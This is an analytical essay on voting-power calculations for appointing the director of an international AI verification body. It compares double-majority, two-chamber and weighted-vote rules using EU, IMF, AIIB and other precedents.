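Suppose a director needs ten of the fifteen votes, and at least three of the ten must come from the five permanent members. To count the winning coalitions, we sort them by the number of permanent members voting yes and work out how many elected members must join them:

| Permanent members voting yes | Ways to choose them | Elected votes needed | Ways to get those votes | Winning coalitions |
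|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 or more | 176 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 or more | 386 | 1,930 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 or more | 638 | 638 |
| Total | | | | 4,328 |

The plain ten-vote rule has 4,944 winning coalitions. Of these, 616 include no more than two permanent members, so they lose under the double-majority rule.

A permanent member belongs to 3,238 of the 4,328 winning coalitions, which gives it (2 × 3,238) − 4,328 = 2,148 swings. An elected member belongs to 2,962 and has 1,596 swings.

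| Measure | Ten votes only, any member | With the second test, permanent member | With the second test, elected member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.097 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.053 |
| Power to prevent action | 0.405 | 0.496 | 0.369 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.056 |

The chance of passage falls only slightly, from 15.1% to 13.2%. A permanent member's power to initiate action rises, even though motions are harder to pass. The member loses 190 swings in coalitions that no longer win, but gains 336 in coalitions of eleven or more members that include exactly three permanent members. By contrast, giving every permanent member a veto cut each one's power to initiate action to 0.020.

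Unlike the rule with five vetoes, this rule can't be rewritten as a single weighted vote. The method in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (Kurz and Napel, 2015) shows why. Suppose two winning coalitions each have three permanent and seven elected members, and the first trades one permanent member for two of the second's elected members. Both now lose, because the first has eleven votes but only two permanent members, and the second has four permanent members but only nine votes. The trade doesn't change the coalitions' combined weight, so if both had enough weight to win before it, they can't both have too little afterwards. Therefore, no set of weights can reproduce the rule.

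These results treat every state separately. In the 5–4–6 council, the US bloc contains three permanent members (the United States, Britain and France) and the Chinese bloc contains two. The second test requires three permanent members' votes, so the US bloc gains a veto. The Chinese bloc doesn't, because the US bloc and the six unaligned members have eleven votes between them, enough to pass both tests.

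| Measure, 5–4–6 council | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action, ten votes only | 0.972 | 0.803 | 0.099 |
| Power to prevent action, with the second test | 1 | 0.800 | 0.086 |
| Banzhaf measure, ten votes only | 0.539 | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| Banzhaf measure, with the second test | 0.547 | 0.438 | 0.047 |
| Shapley–Shubik index, ten votes only | 0.411 | 0.268 | 0.054 |
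| Shapley–Shubik index, with the second test | 0.536 | 0.250 | 0.036 |

Only one of the 256 possible coalitions changes from winning to losing. It consists of the Chinese bloc and all six unaligned members, who together have ten votes but include only two permanent members. It was previously the only coalition that could appoint a director over American opposition. The US bloc's Banzhaf measure rises by just 0.008, because this coalition is rare when everyone votes by coin toss. The bloc's Shapley–Shubik index rises by 0.125, because its one new swing is in the coalition of all eight voters, and a swing there has a weight of 1/8 in that index.

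China would probably notice that the requirement for "three of the five permanent members", though neutral in wording, gives a new veto to only one side.

The United States bloc's veto also depends on Britain and France. If France became unaligned, China, Russia and France could supply the three permanent-member votes required, and neither bloc would have a veto. Each bloc's power to prevent action would then be 0.896. The United States could not count on its bloc's veto, because Britain and France both disagreed with it over the UN's AI panel.

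Requiring four of the five permanent members would be more even-handed. No single state could block a director, but any two permanent members could, so China would need only Russia, and the United States would need only Britain or France. If all fifteen states voted separately, a permanent member's power to prevent action would rise to 0.699 and the chance of passage would fall to 7.8%.

### A chamber for each power

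A treaty could also give each bloc an explicit veto by making it a chamber that must consent to every appointment. Suppose a director needs ten of the fifteen votes and the consent of both the US and Chinese chambers. If the members of each chamber vote the same way, the 5–4–6 council has 63 winning coalitions, each containing both blocs and at least one unaligned member. The same coalitions win when four of the five permanent members must agree.

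| Measure, 5–4–6 council with two chambers | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 63 | 63 | 1 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.008 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.006 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.005 |

The US bloc gains a veto, but its Banzhaf measure is lower than under the plain ten-vote rule because its vote no longer matters when the Chinese bloc votes no. An unaligned member's power to prevent action falls to 1/63, because its vote matters only when both blocs vote yes and the other five unaligned members all vote no.

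In practice, this rule would be very close to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, where the United States and China each have a Banzhaf measure of 0.5 and a power to initiate action of 0.333. The six unaligned governments would have seats and could speak, but they could block a director whom both countries wanted only if all six voted against.

These figures assume that each chamber acts as a unit. If its members instead vote freely and a majority decides, the US chamber needs three of its five members and the Chinese chamber three of its four. Then 2,716 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win, so the chance of passage is 8.3%. The power to prevent action is 0.451 for a member of the US chamber, 0.641 for a member of the Chinese chamber and 0.275 for an unaligned member. Members of the Chinese chamber can block more easily because its majority requirement allows only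 one dissenter.

Neither the United States nor China has an individual veto under this version. Russia and the two elected members could outvote China and give the Chinese chamber's consent, and three American allies could do the same to the United States in its chamber. Each power would therefore probably insist on extra votes in its chamber or a separate veto. The treaty would also have to list the members of each chamber, and a country such as South Korea or India might not want to be on either list.

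The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, already uses chambers. According to Forethought's rough overview, its Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote plus a majority of each of four chambers. Under a rule that a majority of each chamber must vote yes, a two–two split in a chamber of four defeats a motion, but the motion survives if the rule requires only that no chamber has a majority against. For the fifteen-seat council, this weaker wording would raise the chance of passage from 8.3% to 12.4% and cut a Chinese chamber member's power to prevent action from 0.641 to 0.430.

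The main benefit of two chambers is that neither the United States nor China would have to join a body whose director the other could install. Elections to the council would not remove this protection as long as each chamber votes as a unit, because both vetoes stay in place whoever wins.

There is some historical evidence that powerful states want this kind of protection. Forethought says the Security Council has a veto because its permanent members insisted on it, and a supermajority requirement because the other states insisted on that. But chambers may not be enough, because Forethought also says that the Seabed Authority, which lacked weighted voting, failed to bring in the United States.

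The most obvious drawback is vacancies. If each bloc independently accepts half of all candidates, a council with two chambers has to consider about four on average before one passes. If each accepts only three in ten, it has to consider about eleven. The plain ten-vote rule would need about nine in the second case, assuming the unaligned members vote at random, so most of the delay comes from the blocs' disagreement rather than from the extra test. The plain rule fills the post sooner only because it sometimes lets one power prevail despite the other's objection.

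A less obvious drawback of double-majority rules is that they tend to favor lenient candidates. Suppose each bloc accepts 80% of lenient candidates and 20% of strict ones. If only one bloc had a veto, a lenient candidate would be four times as likely to survive it as a strict one. If both blocs had vetoes and decided independently, 64% of lenient candidates and 4% of strict ones would survive, making a lenient candidate sixteen times as likely to get through. The rule would therefore tend to produce a director to whom neither power objects, and the same vetoes could protect that director from removal.

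Separate consent can also apply to changes in the rules themselves. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, amends its founding instrument this way. A draft decision in *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) has the Assembly approve the new text by consensus, after recommendations from the GEF Council, and then send it to the agencies that carry out the fund's work. *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2025) includes the decisions by which the governing bodies of three such agencies approved the instrument and its amendments. A similar procedure in an AI treaty would make the treaty's voting rule hard to change, so a mistake in defining a chamber could last a long time.

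### The two tests in the EU Council

The EU Council's rule is the best-studied double majority. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) requires votes from at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining counts as voting against, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*.

The population test rejects a much larger share of coalitions than the extra test in the fifteen-seat council does. About 35% of all possible coalitions have at least 15 states, but only 13.2% pass both tests, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. The population test therefore rejects more than three-fifths of the coalitions that have enough states. In the fifteen-seat council, requiring three of the five permanent members rejects only about one-eighth of the coalitions with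 at least ten votes.

The study also recalculates the Shapley–Shubik indices for many other pairs of thresholds. Raising the population threshold tends to favour large countries, and raising the number of states required favours small ones. The effects nearly cancel for the Netherlands and Romania, each with about 4% of the population. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%, which would require 17 states. This would favour small countries and lower the chance of passage to 8.4%.

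Lowering both thresholds together, by contrast, can make decisions much easier without greatly altering members' relative power. With thresholds of 14 states and 61% of the population, the chance of passage would rise to 20.8%, while no country's Shapley–Shubik index would change by more than 3.5%. With 13 states and 57%, the chance would reach 30.1%, and no index would change by more than 5.5%. But the indices do not reflect a loss of blocking power that all members share, and that loss could matter more to the United States and China.

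The two tests also explain the rare disagreement between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik rankings in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*. When Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia vote as a bloc, the Banzhaf index ranks the bloc ahead of Germany, and the Shapley–Shubik index ranks it behind. The bloc has about 14% of the EU's population, against Germany's 19%, but it counts as four states. The likely reason for the disagreement is that the Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to large coalitions, which have enough states to pass the state test and can fail only on population. The indices could also disagree when comparing a large bloc of elected members with a small bloc of permanent ones.

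The third part of the EU rule requires at least four opposing states to block a motion. If only three vote against, the motion passes even if the other 24 have less than 65% of the population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that this prevents a very few of the most populous states from stopping a decision. It also makes the rule harder to describe mathematically. Kurz and Napel found that, when the EU had 28 members, an equivalent rule made up only of weighted votes would have needed at least seven of them, all of which a motion would have to pass.

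Researchers usually leave the clause out of their calculations because it affects very few coalitions. On 2022 population figures, it changes the result for 21 of more than 134 million. Each of the 21 is missing three states that together have more than 35% of the population, and in 14 cases two of those three are Germany and France. Without the clause, Germany and France could block a decision with any one of 14 other states, but the clause means they need at least two partners. Because the two countries often work together closely, the clause probably matters more in real negotiations than its negligible effect on the indices suggests.

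A similar clause would suit an AI council that required three of the five permanent members. Without one, the United States, Britain and France could block a director whom the other twelve members supported. Requiring at least four opponents to block a director would prevent this and change the outcome for only ten of the 32,768 coalitions. The US bloc would keep its veto in the 5–4–6 council because it has five votes.

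The number of states the EU requires also depends on who makes the proposal. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) raises the first test to 72% of the members, or 20 of 27, when the Council isn't acting on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. A verification body could do the same when choosing its director, setting a lower threshold for candidates from an independent search panel than for member governments' nominees. Whoever chose the panel would then have power that wouldn't be counted in a calculation based only on the final vote.

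### When a member leaves

Under a double-majority rule, a change in membership can shift power in unexpected ways. In *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) calculated that the eight smallest remaining EU countries would lose power when Britain left, even though every remaining country's share of both the states and the population would rise. Malta's Banzhaf index would fall from 1.79% to 1.71%, while Poland's would rise from 5.07% to 6.54%. By the Shapley–Shubik index, only the four smallest would lose power.

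Rounding explains much of this. When Britain left, the number of states needed to reach 55% fell from 16 of 28 (15.4, rounded up) to 15 of 27 (14.85, rounded up). A small country adds little to the population total, so nearly all of its power comes from being the last state needed to pass the test on the number of states. The population threshold stayed at 65%, and that test became more important as the other became easier to pass.

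Kirsch and colleagues checked this by keeping the requirement at 16 states after Britain's departure. This reversed the pattern, raising Malta's index by 24% and lowering Germany's by about 3%. They also found that every remaining country's Banzhaf index rose when either test was applied alone, so the losses came from combining the two. They conclude that double majorities usually have uneven effects of this kind, but that the EU's unusual mix of a few large countries and many small ones made them much stronger.

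Malta's share of voting power fell, but its own chance of deciding a vote would be almost unchanged. Kirsch and colleagues' figures imply that the total of all the members' Banzhaf measures rose by about 5%, which roughly accounts for the fall in Malta's share. Its power to prevent action probably fell by more than its share did, since about 11% of coalitions could win with 28 members and about 13% can with 27.

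New members can have the reverse effect. If six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, its population would grow by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed would rise from 15 to 19. According to the enlargement study, the smallest existing members would gain power even though their shares of both the states and the population would fall.

The fifteen-seat council would have the same problem if an elected seat fell vacant. Two-thirds of fourteen is 9.33, so a director would still need ten votes, including three from the permanent members. The first test would become harder to pass and the second would matter less often:

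| Measure | Fifteen members | Fourteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent member's Banzhaf index | 8.04% | 7.88% |
| Elected member's Banzhaf index | 5.98% | 6.73% |
| Permanent member's power to prevent action | 0.496 | 0.540 |
| Elected member's power to prevent action | 0.369 | 0.461 |
| Chance of passage | 13.2% | 8.3% |

With one elected seat vacant, a permanent member's share of the power falls, but its ability to block a director rises. If a second elected seat fell vacant, two-thirds of thirteen would round up to nine, and the chance of passage would return to 12.2%. A single vacancy would therefore make it harder to appoint a director than two would. A state that wanted to keep the directorship empty might try to delay the election of one council member, but would have no reason to delay two. The treaty could prevent this by basing the threshold on all fifteen seats and filling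 vacancies quickly, or by setting separate thresholds for a council with vacancies.

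## Weighted votes

The double-majority rules in the fifteen-seat council give each state one vote and add a second test. A weighted rule has a single test but gives some states more votes than others. Negotiators would have to agree on how many votes each state gets and on the threshold, and a small change to either can determine whether the United States or China has a veto over the director.

### A council with 100 votes

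Suppose the fifteen-seat council has 100 votes. The United States has 25, China has 23 and each of the other thirteen members has 4. All fifteen vote separately, and a director needs 67 votes. To count the winning coalitions, we sort them by how the two powers vote:

| United States | China | Other members needed | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 of 13 | 7,099 |
| Yes | No | 11 of 13 | 92 |
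| No | Yes | 11 of 13 | 92 |
| No | No | Impossible | 0 |
| Total | | | 7,283 |

The United States belongs to 7,191 of these coalitions and is missing from the other 92, so it has 7,191 − 92 = 7,099 swings. China has the same number, so each country's power to prevent action is 7,099 ÷ 7,283, or 0.975.

The same count for thresholds of 51 and 85 gives these results:

| Measure | 51 votes | 67 votes | 85 votes |
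|---|---|---|---|
| United States or China: Banzhaf measure | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.023 |
| United States or China: Banzhaf index | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.105 |
| United States or China: Shapley–Shubik index | 0.257 | 0.271 | 0.238 |
| United States or China: power to prevent action | 0.500 | 0.975 | 1 |
| United States or China: power to initiate action | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.012 |
| Each other member: power to prevent action | 0.113 | 0.086 | 0.582 |
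| Chance of passage | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.012 |

Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 nearly doubles each country's power to prevent action (block a director) and cuts its power to initiate action (get a director appointed) by 44%. Raising it again to 85 adds only 0.025 to the power to prevent action, but that is enough to give each country a veto, and it cuts the remaining power to initiate action by 96%.

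The Shapley–Shubik index hardly reflects these changes. It rises by about 6% as the threshold goes from 51 to 67 votes, while the power to prevent action rises by 95%. The Banzhaf index is even more misleading at the top of the range, because it falls by two-thirds when the United States and China both gain vetoes. It falls because blocking takes only 16 votes when the threshold is 85, so any four small members can block a decision, and their share of all swings grows.

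The threshold also determines how easily one power could capture the directorship. If the United States supports a candidate whom China opposes, the candidate needs seven of the thirteen other members at a threshold of 51 votes and eleven at 67. If those members vote at random, the candidate wins half the time at 51 and about 1% of the time at 67. At 85, China can always block the candidate.

Lowering the threshold from 85 votes to 80 leaves the United States and China each with a veto and raises the chance of passage about sixfold, to 7.3%. Negotiators who want both countries to have a veto should therefore look for the lowest threshold that provides it.

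China has two fewer votes than the United States, but this makes no difference at any of the three thresholds in the table. At 67, for example, the United States needs 42 votes from the small members if China opposes it, and China needs 44 if the United States opposes it. The small members have four votes each, so either country needs eleven of them. But at a threshold of 76 or 77, the United States has a veto and China doesn't, because the other members have only 75 votes without the United States and 77 without China. A Chinese negotiator could therefore accept 23 votes at a threshold of 67 but have good reason to refuse them at 76 or 77.

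### The American veto at the International Monetary Fund

The IMF has used weighted votes for decades. The threshold is half the votes cast for most decisions of its Board of Governors, and 85% of the total votes for some of the most important. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) calculated how these rules affect members' power, using the 1999 votes, of which the United States had 17.55% and Japan had 6.30%.

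| Threshold | Chance of passage | US power to prevent action | US power to initiate action | Japan's power to prevent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.167 |
| 65% | 10.1% | 0.998 | 0.112 | 0.608 |
| 70% | 3.2% | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.794 |
| 85% | 0.001% | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 |

The 85% rule gives the United States a veto, but it also lets many groups of other countries block an American proposal. Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF decided everything by simple majority.

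The British economist John Maynard Keynes had raised this objection in 1943, during the negotiations that led to the IMF. The American plan required 80% of the votes for major decisions, and the United States would have had about a third of them. Keynes warned that the rule would limit America's power to obtain changes as much as it strengthened its power to stop them. He said, for example, that gold-producing countries might prevent the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The Americans kept their veto anyway, and in 1969 the IMF raised the threshold from 80% to 85% so that the United States could pay a smaller share without losing it.

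Leech's figures are sound, but his advice depends on treating each vote as a coin toss. At a threshold of 65%, the United States could block 99.8% of winning coalitions by leaving them. The other 0.2% include the case in which the United States alone objects. That case would be very rare if votes were random, but the vote on the UN's AI panel came close to it. A government that fears isolation therefore has a reason to insist on a formal veto, even when its power to prevent action is already close to 1.

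The IMF's Executive Board, not its governors, elects the Managing Director. The election may have several candidates, so measuring voting power in it requires other methods. Most of the board's members represent groups of countries and must cast all their group's votes together. In 1999, Italy itself had 3.3% of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27% on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. Shared seats would create the same kind of voting blocs in a weighted AI council.

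### A threshold that matches power to votes

The United States' Banzhaf index at the IMF is well above its share of the votes at a decision threshold of 50% and well below it at 85%, so the two must match somewhere in between. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* calculates the Banzhaf indices of all 191 members at every threshold from 50% to 87% and compares them with current vote shares to find the threshold at which the two match most closely across all members.

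The study measures the mismatch between power and votes in three ways. The sum of the absolute differences is smallest at 59%. The sum of the squared differences, which gives more importance to large gaps, is smallest at 58%. The largest proportional discrepancy for any one member is also smallest at 58%, when Japan has the largest, at less than 3%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power and 16.49% of the votes.

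About 26% of coalitions can pass a motion at a threshold of 58%, compared with half at a simple majority. The IMF would therefore lose some of its ability to act, though far less than at 85%. The United States would lose its veto, since blocking would take 42% of the votes.

The best threshold depends on how the votes are distributed, so an AI body couldn't simply copy the IMF's 58%. The study also reports a rule of thumb by Ruff:

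Threshold = ½ × (1 + the square root of the sum of the members' squared vote shares)

The formula gives a threshold of 60.91% for the IMF. In the council with 25, 23 and thirteen sets of 4 votes, the squared shares add up to 0.136, so the formula gives 68.5%, which rounds up to 69 votes. The Banzhaf index is then 0.257 for the United States, 0.250 for China and 0.038 for each of the other members. A threshold of 69 gives the smallest sum of squared differences between each member's power and its share of votes. With a threshold of 67, the United States and China each had an index of 0.318. The index changes this much because, at 69, the two need six other members to win together instead of five.

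A close match between power and votes is useful if states have already agreed that the votes are fair, but it doesn't help them decide how many votes each should have.

### What the votes could be based on

Countries could base the votes in an AI body on contributions to its budget, on existing shares in another institution or on the computing capacity that the body would inspect. These would produce very different councils:

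| Basis for votes | US share | Chinese share | With two-thirds needed | With 85% needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF votes | 16.49% | 6.08% | Neither has a veto | Only the United States has a veto |
| UN regular budget, 2025–2027 | 22% | About 20% | Neither has a veto alone | Both have a veto |
| AI computing capacity, 2025 estimate | About 75% | About 15% | The United States decides alone | The United States has a veto, and China is on the borderline |

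Using the IMF's vote shares would favor the United States. Japan has 6.14% of IMF votes, Germany 5.31%, and Britain and France 4.03% each. With the United States, they have 36%, enough to block a two-thirds vote. China, India, Russia and Brazil together have 13.5%, too little to block even a vote that needed 85%.

The IMF's recent history also shows how hard it is to change votes after a treaty has fixed them. In December 2023, its governors approved a 50% increase in members' contributions that would leave their relative shares roughly unchanged. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the contributions had consented, too few for the increase to take effect (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the US Congress had still not approved it. Some Republicans objected that the deal also promised a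 later revision of the shares, which they saw as favouring China. The IMF has since moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, 2026).

The United States and China have much more equal shares of the UN budget. If votes matched those shares and a director needed 85% of them, either country could block a candidate alone. If a director needed only two-thirds, neither could block a candidate alone, but together they could, with 42%. Basing votes on contributions would also give governments that wanted more votes a reason to pay more, although the UN sets its shares by formula and revises them every three years.

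Votes could be weighted by computing capacity, which roughly measures how much each state would be submitting to inspection. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. If two-thirds of the votes were needed, the United States would have a Banzhaf measure of 1 and the other fourteen governments on the council would have zero, so they could not appoint, reject or remove a director. If 85% were needed, China would have a veto only if its share were above 15%. The estimate is far too rough to show whether it is, because it covers only part of the world's capacity and new construction may have changed the shares.

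Weighting votes by computing capacity has a further problem. If votes followed the September draft's register of chip clusters, the director's staff would be measuring the quantity that determined who could dismiss the director. States would have less reason to hide chips, because hidden chips would earn no votes, but they would gain influence by building more of the computing capacity the treaty was meant to limit. A cap on any state's share would reduce these effects. With a cap of 25%, the United States would be close to its position in the 100-vote example.

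Rivals can also agree on equal votes and then arrange the formula to produce them. China and Japan have done this in a regional fund they share with South Korea and the Southeast Asian states. According to AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026), Japan has 28.41% of the votes, and mainland China (25.43%) and Hong Kong (2.98%) together have the same share. The shares are equal because Hong Kong gets no basic votes of its own, and its contribution plus the mainland's equals Japan's.

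The Southeast Asian members have another 28.41% between them, and South Korea has 14.77%. If the Southeast Asian members voted as a bloc and a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, any three of the four voters could pass it, but no two could. South Korea would then have as much power as China or Japan, with about half as many votes as either. Two rivals can therefore have equal votes without dominating a body, if the threshold is high enough that they need a third party even when they vote together.

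### China's veto over a bank president

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a Chinese-led development bank based in Beijing, uses weighted votes to choose its president. Each member appoints one governor to the bank's Board of Governors. Under Article 29 of the bank's founding agreement, published by the UK government, the board elects the president by a "Super Majority" and can suspend or remove the president the same way. Article 28 defines this as two-thirds of all the governors, representing at least three-quarters of the members' total votes.

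A member with more than 25% of the votes has a veto. Votes come from three sources. Each share carries one vote, and each founding member has 600 extra votes. Members also divide the basic votes, which make up 12% of the total, equally among themselves.

AIIB's *Financial Statements 2026 H1* (2026) lists 106 members with 976,322 shares between them on 30 June 2026, of which China held 297,804. China's share of the votes follows in a few steps:

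| Step | Calculation | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members' extra votes | 57 × 600 | 34,200 |
| Total votes, of which the shares and extra votes make up 88% | (976,322 + 34,200) ÷ 0.88 | 1,148,320 |
| Basic votes for each member | 12% of the total ÷ 106 | 1,300 |
| China's votes | 297,804 + 600 + 1,300 | 299,704 |

China has 299,704 of 1,148,320 votes, or 26.1%. (This ignores small reductions for members behind on their payments.) The other members have 73.9%, just short of the three-quarters needed to elect or remove a president, so they can't do either without China.

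China's share of the votes has barely changed since the bank's founding, when Reuters' *China to hold slightly over 30 percent of new development bank* put it at 26.06%. IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* says that Chinese negotiators accepted a smaller share to ease fears of Chinese control but kept a formal veto. The basic and founding votes help explain how China could do both, since they reduce its 30.5% of the shares to 26.1% of the votes.

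China's veto is fairly secure, despite its narrow margin. If other members bought every share still available under the bank's authorised capital, China's share of the votes would fall only to about 25.5%. Other members would need a large group to form a veto. India, Germany, South Korea, Australia, France, Britain and Italy together have 26.7% of the votes, which would be enough, but they would fall short if Italy left.

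China can't install a president by itself. Its candidate also needs the support of other members holding almost half of the total votes, and of 71 of the 106 governors overall. In June 2025 the governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, according to Caproasia's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* (2025). Her election does not show that China's veto was decisive, since other members may have preferred her anyway. But if they later wanted to remove her, they would need China's agreement.

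The AIIB's rule would probably be too one-sided for an AI body if only one power had more than a quarter of the votes. In the 100-vote council, neither power would have a veto. The United States' 25 votes would leave the other members with exactly the 75 they needed. If the United States gained one vote from any small member, it would have a veto, while China would still need three more votes. The phrase "at least three-quarters" could therefore matter as much as the distribution of votes.

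The agreement also deals with two problems that the September draft leaves open. If the presidency falls vacant, the governors can appoint an acting president. Article 29 doesn't require a Super Majority for that, so the bank's default rule, a majority of the votes cast, seems to apply. China could block a permanent president but could not keep the office empty with its votes alone. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement to make vetoes less damaging, although a majority might be tempted to leave its preferred acting director in place indefinitely.

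The other problem is unpaid contributions. The Chemical Weapons Convention normally takes away a debtor's entire vote, but the AIIB reduces the votes attached to the member's shares in proportion to what it owes and leaves its basic votes alone. Paying another state's debts would therefore shift fewer votes under the AIIB's rule.

### Working backwards from a desired distribution of power

Most treaties set the votes first and leave analysts to discover how much power they confer. Negotiators could instead agree on how much power each state should have and then look for votes that produce it. Leech does this by trial and correction. He starts with a guess, calculates the Banzhaf indices and adjusts each member's votes:

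New vote share = old vote share + λ × (target index − current index)

Here λ is a positive number that sets the size of the correction. A member with too much power loses votes and a member with too little gains them. The calculation continues until the indices are close enough to the target.

Suppose the 100-vote council needs 67 votes, and its members want each state's Banzhaf index to match its original vote share: 0.25 for the United States, 0.23 for China and 0.04 for each of the rest. With λ at one half, the first correction works like this:

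| Member | Original votes | Original index | Votes after one correction | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 0.318 | 21.6 | 0.238 |
| China | 23 | 0.318 | 18.6 | 0.216 |
| Each other member | 4 | 0.028 | 4.6 | 0.042 |

The United States had 0.068 too much power, so it loses half of that, or 3.4 votes. After this first correction, every index is close to its target, but more corrections don't steadily improve the result. The second changes nobody's power, because the same coalitions still win. The third makes the United States and China equal again, at 0.246 each. A council of fifteen has a limited number of possible voting rules, so its members' power changes in jumps and may never match a target exactly. The IMF has so many members that Leech could match his targets almost perfectly.

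The correction hardly changes the United States' power to prevent action, which falls from 0.975 to 0.971, but it reduces China's to 0.880. The United States might therefore accept the new weights without much concern, while China might not, even though both lost about the same number of votes.

The share of votes a country needs for a given share of power also depends on the threshold. Leech calculated that, to have 17.55% of the power in the IMF's Board of Governors in 1999, the United States would have needed 14.06% of the votes at a threshold of 50% and 69.78% at a threshold of 85%. An organisation that uses both thresholds can't produce the same distribution of power under each with one set of votes. If the United States had 69.78% of the votes, it could decide every question with a 50% threshold on its own. A treaty that requires a higher majority to appoint a director than to decide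 other matters would face the same problem.

New vote allocations can also have the effect that Luxembourg experienced on many countries at once. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* describes a proposed change to the IMF's rules that would have reduced the vote shares of 38 countries while increasing their power. Dreyer and Schotter studied the proposal in 1980.

To give both the United States and China a veto, each needs enough votes that the other members cannot reach the threshold without it, so the weights can be set without repeated correction. With a threshold of 67 out of 100, each needs at least 34 votes. Together they then have 68 and can appoint a director without any other member. With a threshold of 75, each needs only 26, and together they are 23 votes short. A weighted rule can therefore give both powers a veto and still make them depend on other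 states only if the threshold is above two-thirds.

Another possible target is equal influence for every person in the member states. Penrose studied this by imagining that citizens vote within each country and their government follows the majority. In a country with N voters who decide by coin toss, the chance that one citizen breaks a tie is about 0.8 divided by √N. If one country has four times as many people as another, each of its citizens is half as likely to break a tie at home. The larger country therefore needs twice the voting power for its citizens to have the same influence over the final result.

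Penrose's square-root rule makes each country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population, and a method like Leech's can then find the number of votes each country needs to have that power. China has about four times the population of the United States, so the rule would give it about twice the power. The United States would be unlikely to accept that if it had most of the computing capacity open to inspection.

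The rule also depends on citizens forming their views independently. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), cited in the threshold study's literature review, found that votes proportional to population become fairer when people within a country tend to agree with one another and differ from people elsewhere. On that basis, China's power would be about four times that of the United States. Both versions assume that governments carry out their citizens' wishes, which is particularly doubtful for China, where citizens can't vote out the national government.

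## Elections with more than two candidates

A motion to remove a director either passes or fails, and every vote counts for or against it, so the winning coalitions are clear and the standard indices apply directly. An election with three candidates has no fixed list of winning coalitions. For example, six votes out of fifteen win if the other nine split five to four, but not if all nine go to one candidate. A member's influence then depends on how the council turns its members' rankings into one winner.

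| Method | How it picks a winner |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Each member votes for one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins |
| Plurality with a runoff | If nobody gets more than half the votes, the top two face each other in a second ballot |
| Pairwise majority (Copeland's rule) | Every candidate is compared with every other, and the one that wins the most comparisons is chosen |
| Borda count | With three candidates, a first place earns two points and a second place one, and the most points wins |

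*Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2020) describes a hiring committee whose three groups have six, five and three votes and must choose among five applicants. Given the same rankings, these four methods pick four different applicants. Approval voting, in which members vote for as many candidates as they like, could pick the fifth.

### Changing one ranking at a time

Kurz and colleagues extend the Banzhaf measure to such elections. To find one member's influence:

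1. Give every member a ranking of the candidates at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways.
2. Find the winner under the chosen method.
3. Replace the member's ranking with a different one, leave all the others alone, and see whether the winner changes.
4. Repeat this for every combination of rankings and every possible replacement, and work out how often the winner changes.
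5. Divide by the result for a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

The last step is needed because even a dictator can change its ranking without changing the winner. With three candidates, one of the five possible replacement rankings only swaps the dictator's second and third choices, so only the other four change the winner. Dividing by 4/5 gives a dictator a score of 1.

Suppose the hiring committee uses a Borda count to choose among applicants a, b and c. The group with six votes ranks them b, c, a, the group with five ranks them a, b, c, and the group with three ranks them c, b, a. Applicant b wins with 20 points to 12 for c and 10 for a. The largest group could change the winner with four of its five other possible rankings and the middle group with three, but the smallest group could not change it. Over all 216 combinations of rankings, the number of switches that change the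 winner is 588 for the largest group, 516 for the middle group and 312 for the smallest. Dividing these by 864, the number for a dictator, gives scores of 0.681, 0.597 and 0.361.

With only two candidates, there are two possible rankings, so the only possible replacement is to switch sides. A dictator who switches always changes the winner, so the last step divides by 1. Any other member who switches changes the winner exactly when the remaining votes make that member decisive, so the score is the Banzhaf measure. Each of the three groups scores 0.5 because any two of them form a majority.

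| Three candidates | Six votes | Five votes | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Pairwise majority | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
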